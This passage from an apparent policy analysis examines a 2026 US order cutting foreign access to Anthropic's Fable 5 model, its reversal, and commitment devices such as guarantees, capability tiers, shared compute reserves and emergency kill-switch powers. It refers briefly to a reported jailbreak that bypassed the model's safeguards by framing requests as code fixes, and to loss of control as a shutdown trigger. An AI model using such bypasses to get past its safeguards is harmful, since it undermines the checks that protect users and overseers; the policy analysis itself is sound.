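Published accounts of 11 and 12 June contain a lot about software flaws and very little about foreign customers. Amazon's Andy Jassy mentioned the jailbreak during a call with White House officials on another subject, and they sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Bessent was leading the government's response to Mythos, largely because attacks using it could endanger the financial system. Herrera and Nolan report that Jassy also told Bessent he was worried about every lab's frontier models.

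By the next morning the matter had reached Bessent, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours*, a Politico report (Cai and Haslett, 2026), describes three calls that followed with Dario Amodei. Amodei argued that the bypass was narrow and less dangerous than a general jailbreak. The officials had consulted the National Security Agency (NSA) about Amazon's findings and felt they had "proof". Bessent told Amodei that refusing to withdraw the model was a "bad decision".

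Nobody in these accounts argues that the order would drive foreign customers away. That is fairly weak evidence that the concern was absent, because the officials and company sources who spoke to reporters were still fighting over whether the model was safe. At least one participant, Jeffrey Kessler, must have known the argument. He runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, joined some of the calls, and had spent the previous year dealing with Chinese substitutes for American chips.

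Officials also had reasons to think the gain was large. According to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan summarize, the NSA was pushing for emergency controls even before Fable came out. The administration had approved 111 organizations, many of them overseas, to use Mythos, and Anthropic then said it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of links to China. Semafor reported that the government also suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the Fable jailbreak, though its evidence was unclear and Anthropic said the White House had never raised this.

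By approving those 111 organizations, the same administration accepted some risk so that foreigners could use its best models. Foreign adoption of American AI was also an official goal. In July 2025 President Trump created an export programme in which selected companies offer allies packages of AI infrastructure, tools and models. In return, the companies get faster licence reviews, better access to federal credit and help from American diplomats, according to Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026). The Commerce Department, which issued the June order, is also responsible for promoting exports.

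Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, told Axios the order showed that the programme's strategy was "no longer relevant to decision makers". A White House spokesman, Kush Desai, replied in effect that the government was trying to "balance" innovation and national security. Ball's inference seems too strong, since a government can set aside a goal it still holds in what it thinks is an emergency. But we cannot tell from Desai's statement, made four days after the order, whether anyone weighed the two aims on the day it was issued.

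Fried infers from the scale of the European reaction that Washington underestimated it. Officials may instead have expected some anger but thought it would pass. Sacks wrote that weekend that the issue "should be easily resolved" and that the administration hoped Fable could return as soon as possible. Anyone who expected a cutoff of a few days would probably have put L close to zero. That would have been a mistake if customers cared more about learning that a cutoff could happen than about how long it lasted.

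The third of the four conditions for restraint looks weakest in this case. The officials in charge were responsible for banks, cyber defence and export enforcement, and they decided in about a day. Labs and foreign buyers had the most to lose but no comparable chance to make their case, and a slower decision might have gone differently.

### Why officials changed course

After the order, allies were telling American officials about erosion, so the officials did not have to foresee it. *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (Chan, 2026) reports that Canada's Mark Carney, on his way to the G7 summit, said the episode showed a need to "build out and diversify". Keir Starmer, then the British prime minister, asked for an exemption for British citizens and companies. RUSI reports that European leaders did not discuss the directive when they met Trump and Amodei.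 But *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, says that several countries' representatives had already raised wider access, mainly with Lutnick, at a dinner on 15 June. They discussed a plan to give the most advanced models to "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies.

Allied pressure does not seem to explain the reversal. The official's remark that exemptions were illogical came the day after that dinner. At the summit's lunch on AI, Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis proposed an American-led alliance to set rules for AI, but Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*, reports that nothing binding came of it. When the government first relaxed the order, on 26 June, it did so only for US-based organizations. A government trying mainly to calm its allies would be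 unlikely to relax the order for domestic organizations before allied ones.

Worry about lost foreign customers is harder to rule out. Industry sources told Axios that the order would make it harder to sell American AI abroad, and applications for the export programme were due on 30 June, the day the government lifted the remaining controls. The timing could easily be a coincidence. Lutnick's statement that day mentioned strengthening American leadership in AI, which might include foreign sales, but not customers or allies. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist quoted by Axios, thought the order could be a one-off and that the export programme still had its attractions. If officials agreed, they would have worried less about losing foreign buyers.

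Another possibility is that they realized the order was achieving little. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (Cody 2026) argues that the restriction was hard to sustain while comparable capabilities remained available elsewhere. Rostoum reports that Katie Moussouris, a security expert whom Anthropic asked to review the research behind the order, concluded that the controls harmed American cybersecurity. The supposedly dangerous prompt amounted to asking the model to fix some code, which defenders do every day. Anthropic chose the reviewer, but its own tests of weaker models were consistent with her conclusion.

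This explanation differs from restraint, although both involve substitutes and end with the government restoring access. In Cody's version, officials give up because B is small today, not because L will be large later, as the restraint claim requires. Kahn qualifies the point about substitutes. Several public models could spot many of the same flaws as Mythos, but Mythos could also chain flaws into working attacks without help, and there was no sign that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 could do that. Denying access to Mythos may therefore have been worth more than blocking the particular technique in Amazon's report.

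Pressure from Anthropic achieved little at first. Amodei spent the first weekend on the phone and sent senior technical staff to Washington, but by Tuesday 16 June the talks had ended without a solution. The company's need for a deal probably mattered more. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, points out that open hostility with the administration and the continuing risk that officials might switch its models off again could each have obstructed its share listing. That helps explain why Anthropic offered so much. The government also had legal reasons to settle. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at LawAI, told Fortune that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground".

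The best-supported explanation is a settlement over safeguards. Politico reported on 18 June that the two sides were working on a deal to restore access and develop a joint framework for judging when a jailbreak was seriously dangerous. According to *Fable's return and fallout*, Lutnick's letter of 26 June credited "significant progress" in the talks and Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on standards for security assessments. The reasons officials gave match what Anthropic conceded.

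Anthropic's draft of the framework scores a jailbreak on how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily it could be turned into a real attack, and how easy it is to discover. If Anthropic's tests were right, the technique that started the dispute would have scored very low on the first measure. An agreed scale might have prevented the order, but it would have done so by showing officials that they had little to gain from it.

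Disagreements inside the government may also have contributed to the delay. In a statement quoted by Enterprise AI World, Lutnick said the department had worked with Anthropic "to ensure alignment across the US Government". This wording suggests that different agencies had to agree, although Fortune took it to mean alignment with American interests. The NSA had wanted controls before the launch, while other officials were trying to sell American AI abroad. If those other officials argued that the order was scaring off foreign customers, fear of erosion did contribute to ending it. None of the officials quoted in these reports gave that as a reason.

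The June order is therefore evidence against the strong claim that fear of erosion stops a government from ordering a cutoff. That fear may still make cutoffs shorter or narrower, but the settlement explains why the order ended quickly about as well as that fear does.

Officials had issued no second public order by early December, perhaps because they did not need one. Anthropic has promised to show them its models early, and OpenAI has delayed a launch at their request. Better evidence of restraint would be a case in which a lab refused such a request and the government, worried about foreign customers, let the lab go ahead.

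## Ways to keep the leverage by limiting its use

A government that won't limit its use of a chokepoint voluntarily might still gain by making the chokepoint harder to use. In Clayton and colleagues' model, a dominant state does better if it binds itself to take only a small share of what others earn from its services.

### Why taking less can earn more

In the earlier example, a bank earned 100 with the hegemon's services, 60 without them and 70 if its government banned them early enough for a domestic supplier to improve. Governments expected the hegemon to take the whole gap of 40, so they chose the ban and the hegemon got nothing. Suppose the hegemon commits to taking 20 percent of what the bank earns with access. The hegemon collects 20 and the bank keeps 80, which is more than the 70 it would earn under a ban, so its government has no reason to ban the services.

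The hegemon commits to charging the bank T = µV, where T is the payment, µ is the promised share and V is what the bank earns with access. The bank keeps (1 − µ)V, so its government wants V to be high instead of trying to raise the outside option. The hegemon also stops profiting from weak domestic suppliers, because its income depends on V rather than on the gap between V and the outside option.

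Clayton and colleagues prove that the hegemon gains from such a promise if the share is small enough but not zero. Other countries gain too, though they would be even better off if nobody could coerce them. On this view, a powerful state can benefit from rules that constrain only itself, and bodies such as the World Trade Organization may partly serve that purpose. Clayton and colleagues suspect that China and the United States have become less committed to such rules, which would help explain why many countries are rethinking their dependence on both.

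The model assumes that the hegemon keeps its word, but the hegemon has a reason to break it because other governments set their policies first. Once they have let their banks become dependent, the hegemon could take 40 instead of 20. If they all left the following year, it would gain 20 once and lose 20 every year afterwards. By the formula in the previous section, the hegemon gains from breaking its promise if the discount factor is below 0.5.

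A more generous promise is harder to believe. A hegemon that promised to take only 10 would gain 30 once by breaking its promise and then lose 10 a year, so it would need a discount factor above 0.75 to keep its word. Officials who expect to leave office soon may not be that patient. A promise is therefore more credible if a court, a contract or another government can penalize the hegemon for breaking it.

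For AI, the most useful promise would probably limit when and how a government may cut off access. In the earlier example, the bank faced a 5 percent chance each year of an arbitrary year-long cutoff, so a backup that would save it 20 during a cutoff was worth 1 a year. If a believable guarantee reduced the chance to 1 percent, the same backup would be worth only 0.2 a year. Many customers would then go without one, and the government would keep its full leverage over them. If the guarantee failed, those customers would be worse off than if they had a backup.

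| Arrangement | Who could break it | What breaking it would cost | Adopted by December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written guarantees for allies | The president or a department, more easily if Congress has not legislated | Allies' trust, and whatever they gave in return | No published guarantee |
| Company pledges | The company, or a government that overrides it | Contract claims and lost customers | Yes, by Microsoft for its European cloud |
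| Capability levels by country | US officials or the lab | Little, unless customers can detect it | Informally for some models, without published country levels |
| Collective reserves | Members that keep capacity for themselves | Their own claim to help later | No |

### Written guarantees for allies

Chicago Policy Review proposes a framework under which each ally would know what determines the models it can use, when the United States may restrict them, and what protection it has against a sudden withdrawal. In return, allies with better access would accept common cybersecurity standards, incident reporting, checks on users, and limits on passing the technology on. RUSI also asks what recourse those who are excluded would have.

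If Washington published its criteria for cutting off access, foreign governments would know which conduct puts their access at risk. Advance notice of a cutoff would give a hospital time to switch models, but it would also reduce what Washington could extract by threatening the hospital's government. A right of appeal would offer little protection if the official who ordered the cutoff also heard the appeal.

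A promise from the executive branch lasts only as long as the president wants it to, and one from the Commerce Department alone might be weaker still. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security says in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and directed its November chip rule. Congress could make a guarantee more durable by putting it in a statute and letting foreign customers sue. The allies' own commitments would also help, because an ally that lost access could stop reporting incidents or policing transfers to China.

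No such guarantee was public by early December, which left allies little to rely on. The administration finalized its voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August, but it had not released the text when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, noted in mid-October that the framework was still unpublished and that outsiders could not tell whether it barred labs from sharing models with foreign governments. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* describes similar uncertainty about the "trusted partner" programme, which gives companies early access to new models.

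Britain's experience shows how quickly access can change when it is not guaranteed in writing. Stan (2026) reports in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that in September the White House wanted American officials to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before Britain's AI Security Institute tested them. About two weeks later, the administration had dropped its request that the labs withhold unreleased models, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). This helped Britain but gave it no evident protection against another reversal.

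The nearest thing to a formal alliance on AI is Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to secure AI supply chains. It began in December 2025 with seven countries and had 25 signatories by August 2026, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026). The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) records that the EU joined in late June. Fable 5 was still offline at the time, so the suspension apparently did not deter the EU from closer cooperation, though it may have made membership seem more valuable.

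A group of 35 countries, including some of the same ones, signed a separate statement on AI whose aims include expanding access to it, but that does not limit anyone's power to withdraw access. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarizes what appears to be the same statement as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. In November the United States and nine partners signed another declaration, on protecting sensitive technology. It set up five working groups and imposed no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security*.

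American diplomats have also offered reassurance. In July, Secretary of State Marco Rubio told them to play down foreign fears of an American "kill switch" over AI models, according to a Reuters report cited by The Next Web. Such assurances are easy to give, and a government planning another cutoff would also have reason to give them.

The American AI export programme would be a natural place for something firmer, since a country that buys chips, data centres and models together has a lot to lose. Brookings argued that the June order had "set fire" to that export strategy. In November the Wall Street Journal reported that the government might name more than two dozen companies to the programme, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Administration Plans to Name Nvidia Among More Than Two Dozen AI Firms*. But the programme offers sellers conditional federal help, which does not protect buyers from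 a later order.

### What a company can promise

In April 2025 Microsoft promised to contest in court any government order to suspend its cloud operations in Europe. It said it would write the promise into its contracts with European national governments and the European Commission. It also planned to keep backup copies of its code in Switzerland and give European partners the legal right to use them if a court forced it to stop. Fortune reported that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the backup arrangements were for use "if we ever find ourselves losing".

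Part of this is now in place. Abu-Ltaif and Bullwinkel (2026), who both work for Microsoft, say in *One year on* that the promise to sue is binding in those contracts and that Microsoft has set up a crisis partnership with Delos Cloud, a German company owned by SAP. Their progress report does not mention the Swiss code repository.

Microsoft could break the promise by settling quietly or suing half-heartedly, but European governments could then claim breach of contract, and customers might leave. Its threat to sue is believable because Microsoft has sued the US government before, including four times during the Obama administration. A pledge like this may also be more credible than one from Washington, because officials who want a cutoff cannot cancel Microsoft's contracts by changing their minds.

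However, Microsoft promised only to contest an order, and it would have to obey if the courts upheld it. A lawsuit could also come too late to keep customers online. Anthropic complied with the June letter the same evening, so a judge would have to suspend an order almost immediately.

The pledge also leaves gaps. It concerns orders to suspend cloud operations, which may not include sanctions on one person, such as the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court. It would not have helped Nayara, which is in India and lost service without any public order to Microsoft. If Washington again ordered a lab to withdraw a model, Microsoft's European data centres could keep running, but without that model.

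A frontier lab could copy the Swiss arrangement by leaving a model's weights with a European partner. But weights are the part of a model that export law most plausibly covers, so the government could forbid the transfer by letter. The partner would also need very good security and enough chips to run the model, and its copy would be out of date within a year. No leading lab appears to have offered foreign governments such an arrangement for its best models.

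### Different models for different countries

The United States could also keep its strongest models for a small group and sell weaker ones widely. Chicago Policy Review calls this "capability tiering" and compares it to arms exports, in which allies sometimes get a less advanced version of an American weapon. A fighter aircraft stays much the same after delivery, but a provider can keep changing what a hosted model does and who may use it.

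Suppose the full model is worth 100 to an ally, a restricted version 85 and no access 60. The ally would lose 15 if Washington moved it from the full model to the restricted one, and 40 if Washington cut it off completely. Washington could therefore make a milder threat, and it could also offer better access as a reward. But an ally that had only the restricted version would have just 25 to lose, so Washington would have less leverage over it from the start.

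According to Carnegie Endowment (2025), the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule would have divided the world into three groups to regulate the sale of advanced chips and the storage of model weights. Close allies would have faced almost no restrictions, countries under arms embargoes the tightest, and most of the world something in between. The rule would have limited what a country could obtain to build or run AI, whereas capability levels would determine which version of an American service its people could use.

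A government could look up its group in the published regulation but could not rely on the regulation lasting. The Trump administration dropped it about four months after publication and lost little by doing so, since Biden had made the rule and many foreign buyers disliked it. A future president could drop a list of capability levels just as easily.

Capability levels would also be easy to change in secret. If answers got worse in Warsaw but not in London, Polish users might blame an ordinary software update. An ally could run the same tests every month and compare the results with those from other countries, but the provider might recognize the tests. A promise about capability is therefore hard to enforce unless the provider lets independent testers see which version each country gets.

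Washington has begun to choose which customers can use hosted models, but it has not published country tiers for them. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) described European allies as frustrated by Washington's swings between export controls and wider access. Washington still uses formal country lists for chips. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reported that the November rule required licences for five additional countries.

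### A shared reserve

After the 1973 oil crisis, industrial countries created the International Energy Agency, whose members had to hold emergency reserves and commit to acting together when supplies failed. Just Security's *Combatting AI Coercion and the Unexpected Climate Dividend* proposes similar agreements for AI to guarantee access and reduce the risk of a cutoff, but notes that none exist yet.

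Because members cannot stockpile Fable 5 as they would fuel, they could instead hold spare computing power, keep open-weight models ready to run on it, and agree in advance who could use it in a crisis. This reserve would improve their outside options even if the United States promised nothing. The agreement would also bind the United States if it joined and accepted limits on cutoffs.

A shared reserve of computing power protects well against a government that cuts off one ally to win a concession, but poorly against an order that cuts off every foreigner at once, as in June. If ten countries each needed 100 units to keep essential services running, they could pay for ten units each and give all 100 to whichever member lost access. If all ten lost access, each would get only a tenth of what it needed.

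Members could break the agreement by keeping their computers for themselves. A country that did so would lose its claim on the other members' computers, but a minister whose own hospitals had lost their software might accept that. Spreading the reserve across several countries would limit the damage if one defected.

Some bilateral deals provide a small part of what a collective reserve would. In February 2025 France and the United Arab Emirates agreed on a one-gigawatt data centre in France, with joint investment of up to $50 billion and "virtual data embassies" in both countries. According to Just Security, other countries could copy this kind of cross-border hosting if they included guarantees of continuity and clear rights of access. The deal does not remove the risk of an American chip restriction, and it falls far short of a collective reserve because it covers only two countries.

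### Threatening something in return

A country could try to deter Washington with the threat of retaliation instead of asking it for a promise. The Netherlands has ASML's lithography machines, Taiwan has TSMC's factories for the most advanced chips, the Gulf states have capital and energy, and Australia has minerals. Sim and colleagues advise governments with such leverage to preserve it within allied coalitions and treat it as a deterrent rather than a weapon for routine use.

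Most of these threats work much more slowly than a model cutoff. If the Netherlands stopped selling lithography machines, TSMC could keep using the ones it already had, and American labs could keep using their existing chips. Shortages would get worse as chipmakers tried to expand. A halt at TSMC would stop the supply of new chips sooner, but existing data centres would keep running.

Retaliation would also hit many bystanders, since TSMC supplies chips to companies around the world. Taiwan also relies on the United States for its security. If Gulf investors refused to fund an American lab, it would matter only when the lab next needed money, and other investors might step in. Restricting mineral exports can cause trouble faster, as carmakers learned in 2025, but stockpiles reduce the effect on chipmakers, and few countries have China's control over processing.

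A host country could act quickly by cutting off electricity to an American data centre on its territory. But the owner might move the work elsewhere, and local customers could lose service first.

Delaying retaliation weakens it as a deterrent, especially against governments that care mainly about the near future, which are also the most tempted by a quick gain. Suppose retaliation would cost the United States $10 billion a year. If it started next year and never stopped, a patient government with a discount factor of 0.9 would treat it as a loss of $90 billion today, and an impatient one with a factor of 0.5 would treat it as a loss of $10 billion. If the cost started in the third year instead, those figures would fall to about $73 billion and $2.5 billion.

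Using counter-leverage also encourages the United States to find a substitute, just as a model cutoff encourages customers to find one. Chicago Policy Review observes that the more indispensable a foreign supplier becomes, the more pressure Washington feels to build a domestic replacement. China's 2025 controls on rare earths pushed the United States to do this. A Dutch ban on exporting chipmaking machines to American companies would probably prompt far more spending, because the machines are so important to the chip industry.

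The Lowy Institute commentary argues that countries should act together, since it is harder for one state to dominate when many others have a stake. A joint threat would be stronger, but it would require the Dutch government to risk ASML's sales because an Australian ministry had lost access to an AI model. The Dutch have so far restricted ASML's exports partly to satisfy Washington, so they might not join a coalition against American pressure.

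### Keeping an emergency power

Governments may sometimes need to switch off a model immediately, and allies should want them to be able to. For example, if a lab learned that its newest model gives anyone who asks reliable instructions for making a biological weapon, guaranteeing allies 90 days' notice before a shutoff could lead to deaths.

Chicago Policy Review accepts this and recommends that revocation remain an emergency safeguard, not a routine source of leverage. But officials who want leverage can also declare an emergency. War on the Rocks argues that the June episode went wrong because the government had no "trusted, standardized process" for assessing the risk and choosing a proportionate remedy. *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (Maldonado, 2026) proposes that Congress define the power.

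The proposed AI Kill Switch Act would partly separate safety from trade. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order emergency action against AI systems that could cause catastrophic harm (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). The department would consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. One possible trigger for an order is a loss of control over an AI system (TechRepublic, *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI*, 2026).

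Giving the power to another department does not guarantee restraint. The Next Web reports that critics fear an administration could use the power as a political weapon. Unless Congress also limited the export-control route, officials could choose whichever procedure had fewer requirements.

An order's scope is a clue to its purpose. If a model is dangerous in anyone's hands, a safety order should normally apply to Americans too. The June letter named only foreigners, although an American criminal could have used the same jailbreak. The government may sometimes have good reason to single out a hostile state, but that would not explain cutting off Canada.

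Congress could also make emergency orders expire after two weeks unless a court or an independent panel renewed them. Officials could show their evidence in confidence to allied testers such as Britain's AI Security Institute. That would make a false alarm more embarrassing for the officials without making instructions public for attackers to use.

The conditions for ending an order also matter. In June, Anthropic promised to fix the reported weakness and also to provide early access to future models. A rule requiring officials to restore access once the danger had passed would have reduced their bargaining power. They could still have asked Congress to require early access from every lab, and Anthropic's foreign customers would not have been without service while Congress decided.
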